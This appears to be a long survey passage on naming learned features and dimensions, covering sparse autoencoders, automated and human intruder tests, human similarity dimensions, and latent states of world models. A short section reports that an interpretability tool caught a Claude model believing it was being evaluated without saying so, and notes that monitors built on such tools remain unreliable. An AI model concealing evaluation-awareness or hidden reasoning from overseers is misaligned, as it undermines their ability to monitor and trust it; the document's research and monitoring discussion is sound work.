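Word intrusion needs only a ranked list of words, so it can also be used on models other than topic models. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and each position in the list, called a dimension, ranks the whole vocabulary by value. In an ordinary embedding, the top words of a dimension tend to have little in common, because training only requires similar words to have similar lists overall. Murphy and colleagues in 2012 and Faruqui and colleagues in 2015 worked on sparse embeddings, in which most of a word's numbers are zero, and planted intruders among the top words of each dimension they tested. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues used word intrusion to test SPINE (sparse interpretable neural embeddings), which makes ordinary embeddings sparse with a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers now apply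 networks of this kind to language models.

A unit in an image-recognition network responds more strongly to some pictures than to others, though it has no top words as a topic does. Borowski and colleagues (2020) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people two images and asked which one strongly activates a given unit, so random guesses would be right half the time. Borowski and colleagues found that natural photographs explained a unit better than images synthesized to excite it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that making vision networks larger did not by itself make their units easier to interpret, much as topic models that predicted better had not produced more meaningful topics.

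### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each token (a word or part of a word), a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, one for each internal unit, or neuron. Individual neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of text. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write explanations for neurons. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

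A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard version:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the model's activity, h lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize

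‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations).

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalizes using features. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a mixture of directions, just as a document in a topic model is a mixture of topics.

Suppose two neurons have activities 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild this from two features, one per neuron, with activations that add up to 7. But if it has a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the same activity from that feature alone, with an activation of 5. The penalty is lower with the single feature, so training tends to give frequent combinations their own features.

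Like topics, the features come without names, but there are far more of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders with between about 16,000 and 1 million features each.

### Explanations written and scored by models

The method of Bills and colleagues has become standard for features as well as neurons, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). It has three steps:

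1. A program runs a large body of text through the network and records where the feature is active.
2. A language model reads some of the activating passages and writes a short explanation of what they share.
3. A language model receives the explanation and predicts where the feature will be active in new passages.

In the original version, called simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, which takes a lot of computing. Two later versions have simpler tasks. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature activates on a highlighted token.

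All three versions score the explanation along with the feature. If the predictions are poor, the feature may have no theme, or it may have a clear one that the first model described badly. The prompt and the choice of passages also affect the result. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore leaves out the explanation and returns to the design of the 2009 intrusion test.

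### Four texts and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each item in their test covers one feature and contains five texts of 32 tokens. Four of the texts activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing would find the intruder 20 percent of the time.

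The four genuine texts always activate the feature about equally strongly, because Paulo and Belrose sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten groups and drew all four texts from one group. Grouping by strength matters because people who inspect a feature usually look at its strongest examples, as readers of a topic look at its top words.

People found 65 percent of the intruders on average across 56 features, and 78 percent when the texts were the ones that activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Accuracy fell for weaker activations but stayed above chance.

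Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. People usually did somewhat better than Claude, so there was little sign that it relied on patterns people can't see. The small model Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 percent of the intruders.

The next table gives the ordinary correlations between the results of several automatic methods and the human results on the same 56 features. Embedding scoring, which Paulo and Belrose also introduced, uses a small embedding model to check whether a text that activates the feature is more similar to other texts that activate it than to texts that don't.

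| Method | Uses a written explanation | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude finds the intruder | No | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.69 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.50 |
| Embedding scoring | No | 0.48 |

The explanations may have lowered the fuzzing and detection scores, but those tasks also differ from the one people did, so some of the gap would probably remain even with perfect explanations. Embedding scoring is fast but depends little on which tokens are highlighted.

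The correlation of 0.85 is higher than the 0.74 to 0.77 between two groups of people on single topics. This is surprisingly high because people saw only 10 to 20 items per feature. If people solve 65 percent of a feature's items, the standard error of that rate with 15 items is about 12 percentage points. The wide range of scores helps explain the high correlation, since some features were close to chance and others nearly perfect.

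The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who had designed the task and knew how features tend to behave. Studies of topics have found large differences between people who know the material and people who don't. The two judges agreed well with each other (0.87 on 40 features, with only three to five items each), but Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. The result also may not hold for today's language models, which are many times larger than SmolLM2.

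In a further experiment, all five texts activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength from the rest. If features responded to the same thing at every strength, this intruder could be found only by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 percent of the time when a very weak example was hidden among very strong ones. With a strong example among weak ones, it did worse than chance, at about 13 percent, perhaps because the strong example fit the theme most clearly and one of the weak ones looked more out of place. Many features therefore respond to somewhat different things at different strengths, and a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones.

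### Understanding a feature without naming it

Paulo and Belrose consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. They reject the assumption, made in most evaluations, that an interpretable feature must have a meaning someone can state briefly. People have plenty of intuitive knowledge that they can't put into words. Someone may recognize a friend's writing style at once without being able to say what gives it away, and would fail a test that required a one-sentence description despite having that ability.

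The experiment supports part of this view. People could sort the texts without seeing an explanation, so the task doesn't require one. But they may well have put the pattern into words for themselves as they worked. To show that people can understand some features without being able to put them into words, a study would have to find features on which people do well in the intruder test, then show that even careful descriptions by those people don't help others predict the features' activity.

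A person who understands a feature only intuitively can't easily explain it to a colleague or describe it in a safety report. Two people can also find the same intruder for different reasons, one thinking of "animals" and the other of "mammals", and they would only discover this by describing what they saw. Paulo and Belrose have a good case for testing features before labeling them, but most uses of a feature still need the label.

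### What the judge was looking at

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the intruder test to features of Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received four stretches of protein in which a feature was active and one in which it was not. The active positions were highlighted, and the protein's name and some database notes were included.

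The judge's accuracy on control items varied with the length allowed for its answer. These items depended only on the kind of amino acid. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the answer to 16 tokens, the judge found 17 percent of the intruders, slightly worse than guessing. With 512 tokens, it found 97 percent.

Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 features and counted a feature as interpretable if the judge found at least half of its intruders. Only 17 passed, so a researcher who tests every feature spends most of the effort on features that fail. They tried two ways to choose features in advance. The first was to compare autoencoders trained from three random starting points and keep the features that had a close counterpart in the other two. The second was to keep features for which at least half of the active positions had the same amino acid.

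| Features tested | Number | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 12% |
| Stable across training runs | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| Mostly one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The amino-acid filter found more of the interpretable features and needs only one autoencoder. However, Jedryszek and Crook devised it after seeing how the judge behaved on these same features, so it may do worse on new ones.

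It worked because the judge paid attention to little besides the highlighted amino acids. A simple rule that compared only those amino acids found 36.3 percent of the intruders, and Claude found 34.3 percent. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. A feature that always responds to the same amino acid is interpretable, but the test gave little evidence of whether the judge could recognize anything subtler. Jedryszek and Crook suggest using intruders with the same amino acid as the genuine examples, which is like planting "sparrow" instead of "apple" among the names of mammals. The experiment on SmolLM2 may have the same weakness, since a judge who sees "because" highlighted in four texts doesn't need to read the rest of each text.

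Claude also described each feature in a separate step, and Jedryszek and Crook turned the descriptions into predictions they could check against a protein database. For instance, a feature described as "fires on zinc-coordination residues" should be active mostly at known zinc-binding sites. They compared each feature's active positions with other positions that had the same kind of amino acid, so that a description couldn't pass just by naming the right amino acid. They could test the claims about context in 16 descriptions, and 11 of those passed.

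One feature responded to the amino acid histidine in the pattern His-Arg-Asp. It was active at 9 of the 23 places where the pattern occurs, a rate 114 times as high as for histidines in general. The stability filter would have discarded this feature and all four features for zinc binding. One of the zinc features also failed the intruder test, with a score of 0.42, although the database supported its description. A researcher who used either the filter or the test as a strict cutoff would have lost some of the most specific features in the set. The study had no human judges and covered one layer of one model.

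### Wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues came across a wrong label while testing whether features help with classification. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and, for each one, looked for the single feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that best separated the two answers. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation of each selected feature based on the texts that activated it.

In a task about whether something is Italian, one feature was more active on an Italian example than on a non-Italian one 98.9 percent of the time. But its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the passages shown to GPT-4o came from papers by Italian scientists. The label would then fit those passages but misdescribe the feature, much as "addiction help" fitted a topic's top words but not its tweets.

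Success at a task doesn't always show what a feature stands for. Another feature, labeled "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with a score of 0.78 on the same measure, where guessing would score 0.5. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect a chance association in the data. If so, the label may still be right. The Italian feature's score is too high for a chance association to be a likely explanation.

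A label can also be true but too broad. A feature for "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room". Someone using such a feature to detect a dangerous subject would miss it in some languages. Kantamneni and colleagues give these cases as examples but do not estimate how common wrong labels are.

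The intruder test would not catch the French problem, because it draws its genuine examples from texts that activate the feature. Finding what a feature misses requires examples chosen for their meaning. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for images. They match features to concepts that people have marked in images, then use pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute to see whether the matching feature responds to the change. They found that autoencoders with very many features can do worse on this test, and that moderate sizes gave the most interpretable results. Feature absorption, a known problem, may contribute. A general feature, such as one for birds, can fail to activate on some birds because a more specific feature activates instead.

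### What happens when a feature changes

All of these tests concern when a feature is active. But later layers use activity along a feature's direction to compute the next word, so a label may also describe what the feature does. This question did not arise for topic models, because they play no part in writing the documents. Changing a topic's proportion changes the model's summary of an article but not the article itself.

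Researchers can change a feature in two ways. In ablation, they set it to zero and see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes:

x_steered = x + α × m × v

Here v is the direction, m is a typical high activation of the feature, and α sets the strength of the push. If a feature labeled "cake" makes the model mention cake in answers about travel, this is evidence for the label that no collection of activating texts could provide.

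The texts that activate a unit may not reveal its effect. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and also seemed to have unrelated functions. On closer inspection, it was often active when the next word would be "boat". The labeling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Some researchers therefore test an explanation by how well it predicts the effect of changing the feature.

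Wang and colleagues examined whether more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, varying the design and the number of features active at once. The interpretability score was the share of correct predictions that a language model made from its own explanations. For steering, another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

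steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A model that writes only "cake" therefore scores zero, even though it mentions the concept.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with several hundred features active at once. These figures compare averages for whole autoencoders. Coherence scores had matched human judgments much better for whole topic models than for single topics, so a single feature's interpretability may predict even less reliably whether it can steer.

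Wang and colleagues then selected features by amplifying each one, measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and favoring the features that changed it most. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

Interpretability did not predict which autoencoders gained most from this selection (τ = −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective features. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain, not the final steering score, and a large percentage gain is easier for an autoencoder that steers badly at first. The weak correlation before selection is stronger evidence that a good explanation of when a feature is active is a poor guide to what it can do.

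### Practice in late 2026

Researchers now disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Cammarata argues that the neurons of modern networks are already understandable, and that neurons seemed hopeless to interpret because of weak tools and flaws in early networks. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons, counting their positive and negative activity separately, have one main job. The figure depends on what counts as one job, the same judgment people make when they decide whether a topic has a single theme.

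Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this idea on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on its neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model then used the descriptions to distinguish activating passages from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This was the least demanding of their tests because random text is an easy contrast. In another test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activity with activity predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. Paulo and Belrose had earlier tried to replace sparse autoencoder features with predictions from descriptions and got mostly negative results, but the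 two attempts used different networks and methods.

Two leading teams have moved away from explaining whole networks part by part. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, which now favors work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

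Some newer tools produce words directly, with no list of features to label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a moment of internal activity in text, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activity, but does not directly reward truth or readability. The two copies could in principle develop wording that serves this purpose but misleads people. A similar circularity arises when one language model approves another's labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

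*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead reads out the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues could also intervene on these concepts, which tests their effects as well as their names. But they describe these concepts as a small part of a model's activity, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If Paulo and Belrose are right that some features have meanings that nobody can put into words, the lens is likely to miss them.

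Anthropic already bases some of its model monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

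## Naming dimensions learned from human similarity judgements

A feature of a neural network can be hard to name because it matches no concept that people have. Concepts learned from people should be easier to name, and psychologists can learn them without asking anyone to describe them. In 2020, Martin Hebart, Charles Zheng, Francisco Pereira and Chris Baker published a study in which people saw photographs of three objects at a time and picked the one least like the other two. A program used only these choices to work out a set of dimensions on which the objects differ. As with topics, people then had to name the dimensions.

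Word intrusion also asks people to pick the odd one out, but it tests a group of words that a model has already formed, and the right answer is the planted word. Hebart's team had no right or wrong answers in their task, and used people's choices to learn which objects they group together and why.

### From choices to dimensions

The study used 1,854 objects, which form about 1.06 billion sets of three. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the study, Riesenhuber (2020) reports that the team collected 1.46 million choices from around 5,000 people online, covering only 0.14 percent of the sets. The team worked on the assumption that a few dimensions would explain most choices, in which case a small sample could reveal them.

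Whether two objects seem similar depends on the third object shown with them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

The model gives every object a weight of zero or more on every dimension. To get the similarity s of two objects, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j, and leaves out k, is

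p(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / ( exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk) ).

Training adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices probable, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty leaves most objects with only a few dimensions that matter. The weights in this example are invented:

| Object | "Food" | "Drink" |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 |
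| Table | 0 | 0 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 with everything. People therefore pair the tomato with the milk with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79. Milk and wine have a similarity of 5, so replacing the table with wine lowers the probability of pairing the tomato with the milk to 0.05.

The program started with 90 dimensions, and the team kept the 49 that had substantial weights. The team tested these dimensions by having new participants judge every set of three among 48 of the objects. The model predicted how similar people found these objects with an accuracy close to the limit set by disagreement between people.

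### Naming a dimension and using it

According to Riesenhuber, people labeled most of the 49 dimensions easily and very consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red". To test whether people could also use a dimension, the researchers showed participants example photographs of objects with high and low weights on it, then asked them to rate other objects on the same scale. These ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of the objects.

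Participants in this test could identify the dimension from the photographs alone, without a name. The result supports Paulo and Belrose's view that people can grasp a concept without a written explanation, but it does not test the labels. To test them, a second group could rate the objects after reading only a label such as "food-related". If their ratings predicted similarity less well than those of people who had seen the photographs, the label would be incomplete.

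### From 49 dimensions to 66

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection to 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. The number of dimensions rose to 66, as they had predicted from smaller samples of the data. Many of the old dimensions remained, but some split. One that had mixed plants with the color green became two, and a dimension for desserts appeared where there had been only one for food.

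Overall, the new dimensions predicted choices no better than the old ones (64.1 percent correct, compared with 64.6 percent, where guessing would get 33.3 percent). But they were better at predicting which members of a category, such as animals or vehicles, people find most alike, with improvements on seven of eight sets of ratings. "Food" was a fair name for what the smaller dataset could show, and more data revealed distinctions within food. The analyst chooses the number of topics in a topic model, but here the number of dimensions depended on the amount of data, and Hebart and colleagues estimated that it would level off at about 67.

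The dimensions also depend on what people are comparing. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) applied the method to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

The dimensions describe what people have in common and leave out a good deal. Because people disagree, no model that makes the same predictions for everyone could get more than about 68 percent of the choices right. When the same person saw the same three objects again, the two choices agreed 86 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, since the repeats came only 16 to 20 questions later and people may have remembered their answers. Even so, some people probably group objects by concepts that the shared dimensions do not contain.

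### The same questions for language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two AI models the 4.7 million questions. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. For each model, they kept 66 dimensions to match the number in the human set. They counted a dimension as easy to interpret if a single label could explain it clearly, and as matching a human dimension if the two correlated above 0.4.

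| Who made the choices | Easy to interpret | Match a human dimension |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 of 66 (94%) | |
| GPT-3.5 | 60 of 66 (91%) | 31 of 66 (47%) |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 57 of 66 (86%) | 42 of 66 (64%) |

At least 29 of GPT-3.5's dimensions were therefore easy to name but had no close human counterpart. Some were more specific than the human dimensions, such as "frozen treats" and "hot drinks". Neither model had dimensions for colors like red and black. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, because its descriptions covered objects in general, not the particular photographs. The threshold for a match is lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance and can give many objects different scores.

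The researchers labelled the dimensions themselves. Ten of them looked at the 12 top images for each dimension and wrote one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a name. They also used images to name GPT-3.5's dimensions, so they could have named a visual likeness that the model had never seen. However, when Du and colleagues applied the method to random representations, they could not interpret any of the dimensions, so the method does not make everything look meaningful.

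E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, then used the names of the human dimensions as training material. For each human choice, a program deletes one dimension at a time and finds the deletion that most changes the predicted probability. In the tomato, milk and wine example, deleting "drink" lowers the probability of pairing milk with wine from 0.91 to 0.16, while deleting "food" raises it to 0.96. The program would therefore treat "drink" as the reason for the choice. A language model turns that name into a written explanation, and another model trains on the explanation and the choice.

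This training raised the models' accuracy in predicting human choices to between 56 and 57 percent on new questions. But the improvement does not show that the names are right, because the models also learned from the choices themselves. The participants did not give these reasons either. If a dimension has the wrong name, the models learn to give a false reason for a correct answer.

### An animal dimension that responds to cages

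Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the method to VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they derived its choices from its internal activity. For each set of three photographs, they counted the two with the most similar activity as the pair it chose. They obtained 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices. They also used a newer version of the method to obtain 68 dimensions from the human data.

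Twelve people labeled the network's dimensions. For each one, they saw 30 photographs in five rows, ordered from the highest weights to more moderate ones, and wrote up to five labels. Expert raters sorted the network's dimensions and the human ones into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear, without knowing which were which. They rated 9 percent of the network's dimensions unclear, compared with 7 percent of the human ones. Two raters agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a dimension reflected one concept, several, or none they could interpret.

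Mahner and colleagues then checked whether the network's dimensions matched their labels. They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that drove a dimension, generated images to maximize it, and altered photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black. The results largely agreed with the labels.

Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with the human ones. The closest pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, so they looked for photographs on which a pair disagreed. The network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for cages, mesh and natural objects that were not animals. Its "string" dimension responded to things that were not like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

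Like the intruder test for features, the heat maps and generated images were unlikely to reveal what a dimension missed. The human dimension provided an independent list of animals to check the network's against, but this check is possible only where a human dimension resembles the network's. The 9 percent figure also understates the problem, because raters could recognize a theme in a dimension that did not follow it reliably.

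### Judgments and internal activity

The human dimensions may have been so easy to name because they came from judgments. To choose the odd one out of three objects, people look for something the other two share, and they can often put what they notice into words. The objects also all had everyday names. By contrast, activity inside a network or a brain can also include distinctions that never affect a judgment.

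A comparison by Du and colleagues supports this explanation. They measured how similar 48 objects were for Qwen2-VL, a model that handles text and images, first from its answers to odd-one-out questions and then from its internal image features. The similarities from its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, but those from its features at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two correlations were almost the same (0.51 and 0.49), so the gap does not appear in every model. Qwen2-VL's features also came from the part that processes images, and features from later parts may match its answers more closely.

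A larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), derived its dimensions from network activity alone. It broke down the activity of each of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other networks. Online workers looked at the top 64 images for each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether the images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78 percent of the dimensions most specific to one network, but for only 4 percent of the most widespread ones. Yet the specific dimensions contributed just as much to a network's overall pattern of similarities as the widespread ones, so describing a network by its nameable dimensions alone would miss a substantial part of what it represents.

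VGG-16's dimensions also came from activity, yet raters found most of them clear. This may be partly because the network was trained to recognize categories that people had named. In the 2026 study, among networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, those trained to recognize objects and scenes had the most widespread dimensions.

Brain recordings offer a more direct test. *Visual Semantic Encoding and Identification of Naturalistic Movies* used light to record people's brain activity while they watched films, and modeled the responses using 1,708 WordNet categories. It took 56 components to explain 80 percent of the variance in the models' coefficients. The study grouped these coefficients into three clusters, adjusted them using WordNet's hierarchy to make them easier to interpret, and then described them. It interpreted one cluster as social and animate agents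 because it had high values for people and animals and low values for artifacts and textured scenes.

That name is reasonable, but the method made it likely that some name would fit. Each cluster was a weighted list of categories that already had names, so it could not include activity related to anything else. Reducing the data to three clusters also removed much of the detail that might have been hard to describe.

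Other studies of brain recordings have also found few dimensions to name. *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* (2010) found only four factors common to all of the first four participants it analyzed. These explained 29 percent of the variation in the factors found for each person. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025) found three to five reliable components per person.

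The remaining activity is not all noise. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) found reliable information across as many dimensions as the recordings could distinguish, and concluded that brain maps and semantic interpretations can show only a small part of it. A short list of named dimensions is therefore far from a full account of the activity, though the rest may still have a describable meaning.

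Peterson and colleagues (2018) point out, however, that similarity judgments contain details that researchers cannot recover from activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024) therefore starts from the judgments and uses the 66 dimensions learned from them to predict brain responses to photographs. Every dimension has a name before the analysis begins, but the method can only find activity related to distinctions people already make when they compare objects.

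## Naming the latent states of a brain-like world model

Researchers who record brain activity can show people photographs of things that already have names, but nobody would have a list of the concepts that a brain-like AI developed for itself. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, discusses such an AI in his series of posts "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety". A brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) would learn and think on principles similar to the human brain's. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes these principles as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. The system would learn a model of the world and use it to plan, and a reward function written by programmers would shape which plans it favors.

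### A world model without names

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. The learning rules and the large-scale wiring are innate, but the cortex produces nothing useful to the animal until it has learned something. Other parts, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, work from birth. Byrnes thinks many computational neuroscientists would accept most of this and most evolutionary psychologists would reject it. If the critics are right, a system modeled on the brain might have some built-in concepts, and its designers would know where to find them.

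For an AI, learning from scratch means that programmers write the learning algorithm but not the knowledge. The result would be one or more huge data structures full of unlabeled information. Byrnes's examples range from the usual color of tires to a technique for a type of math problem that nobody can describe. If the system had learned the concept of curing Alzheimer's disease, that would be in the data too. Programmers who wanted the system to pursue that goal would have to find the concept, and a wrong label could give the system the wrong goal, whereas a wrong topic label misleads readers.

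Hierarchical predictive coding is one theory of how the cortex learns such a model. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version for vision in 1999. In this theory, each level of the cortex holds an estimate of what is causing the activity in the level below. It sends down a prediction of that activity, and the lower level sends back the error, which is the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. The higher level then adjusts its estimate to reduce this error while staying close to the prediction from the level above it. The connections also change, more slowly, to reduce future errors. A low level might represent edges, a middle level a hand, and a high level someone making tea. These estimates are the latent states that would need names. Researchers have built small networks of this kind, but no such system exists at the scale of a brain. Byrnes's point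 about unlabeled contents applies to any algorithm that learns from scratch, whether or not this theory is right.

### Attempts to name states in existing world models

The closest existing systems are smaller world models that learn from video or simulations. One example is Dreamer, a family of programs that practice actions inside their own learned models. One limitation of Dreamer, according to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), is that its states may be hard to interpret.

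In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) tried to name features of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of videos. Tjitrahardja trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on clips filmed by people wearing cameras. In half of the clips, an object changes, for example in shape or texture, and annotators had marked the frame where the change begins. Tjitrahardja picked the ten features whose activity rose most around that frame and looked at five clips for each. Tjitrahardja tentatively described five of the features, including one for a hand changing its hold on an object and one for a hand approaching an object before contact. The other five remained ambiguous. Ten further features, whose activity fell around the change, shared only a vague pattern of the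 person continuing to do the same thing.

The five descriptions could easily fit too many features. The clips for each feature came from videos in which an object changes, and in every clip the feature peaked close to the moment of change. People usually have their hands on or near an object at such moments, so "handling an object" would suit almost any feature whose clips were chosen this way. A better check would be an intruder test, in which judges look for a clip that shows a similar moment but did not activate the feature. Tjitrahardja presents the features as candidates for further auditing, and the study examined 20 of them, about 0.1 percent of the total.

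Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, started from the names of objects. They used software to mark cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights in 300 road images, then searched three driving world models for the single unit that best matched each kind of object. A unit was either one feature or a small group of related ones. When they measured units by the strength of their activity, the best method had an average F1 score of 0.35. It scored 0.67 for roads, so the other three kinds averaged only about 0.24. Even the unit that best matches a familiar kind of object can therefore be a poor detector of it.

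One type of autoencoder reconstructed the models' activity slightly less accurately than a standard one but agreed better with the named objects and relations. Topic models had shown a similar mismatch between prediction and meaning. Tao and colleagues also tested two units, one associated with cars and one with roads, by changing them in simulated driving. Each change prevented a collision, but the researchers had searched for scenes and changes that would work, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the model's original activity. The tests are therefore weak evidence that the labels describe what the units normally do.

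Sometimes a combination of units, rather than a single unit, represents a concept. *LpWM* (2026) describes a world model trained in a simulated environment with different rules of motion in different zones. The set of active features identified the zone almost perfectly, while the strength of their activity was a better guide to the exact position. A zone's name would therefore apply to a combination of features. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) cites a similar finding for VideoMAE, a video model that represents the direction of motion across many units. Labeling these units one at a time could miss the direction.

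The layer researchers examine also matters. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 and a version of VideoMAE represent physical variables most clearly in their middle layers and less clearly towards the output. Some researchers also change what they have named to see whether the model uses it. *Causal Physics Steering* does this for physical concepts, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) for features of a robot's control program.

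### How latent states differ from topics

A topic consists of words, but a latent state might stand for the weight of a bag, the sound of a key in a lock, or a half-finished plan. It has no top words for people to read or for a coherence score to use. Recorded situations can take the place of words, as texts and images did in tests of neural network features. But a recording of the surroundings may not show what the system is planning or imagining. Suppose a state is active whenever the system considers asking for help. The recordings of those moments might have nothing visible in common, so people would fail the intruder test even though the state has a clear meaning. Byrnes also mentions the thousands of hard-to-describe heuristics that a charismatic salesperson uses. People might learn to recognize one of these in recordings and still be unable to label it.

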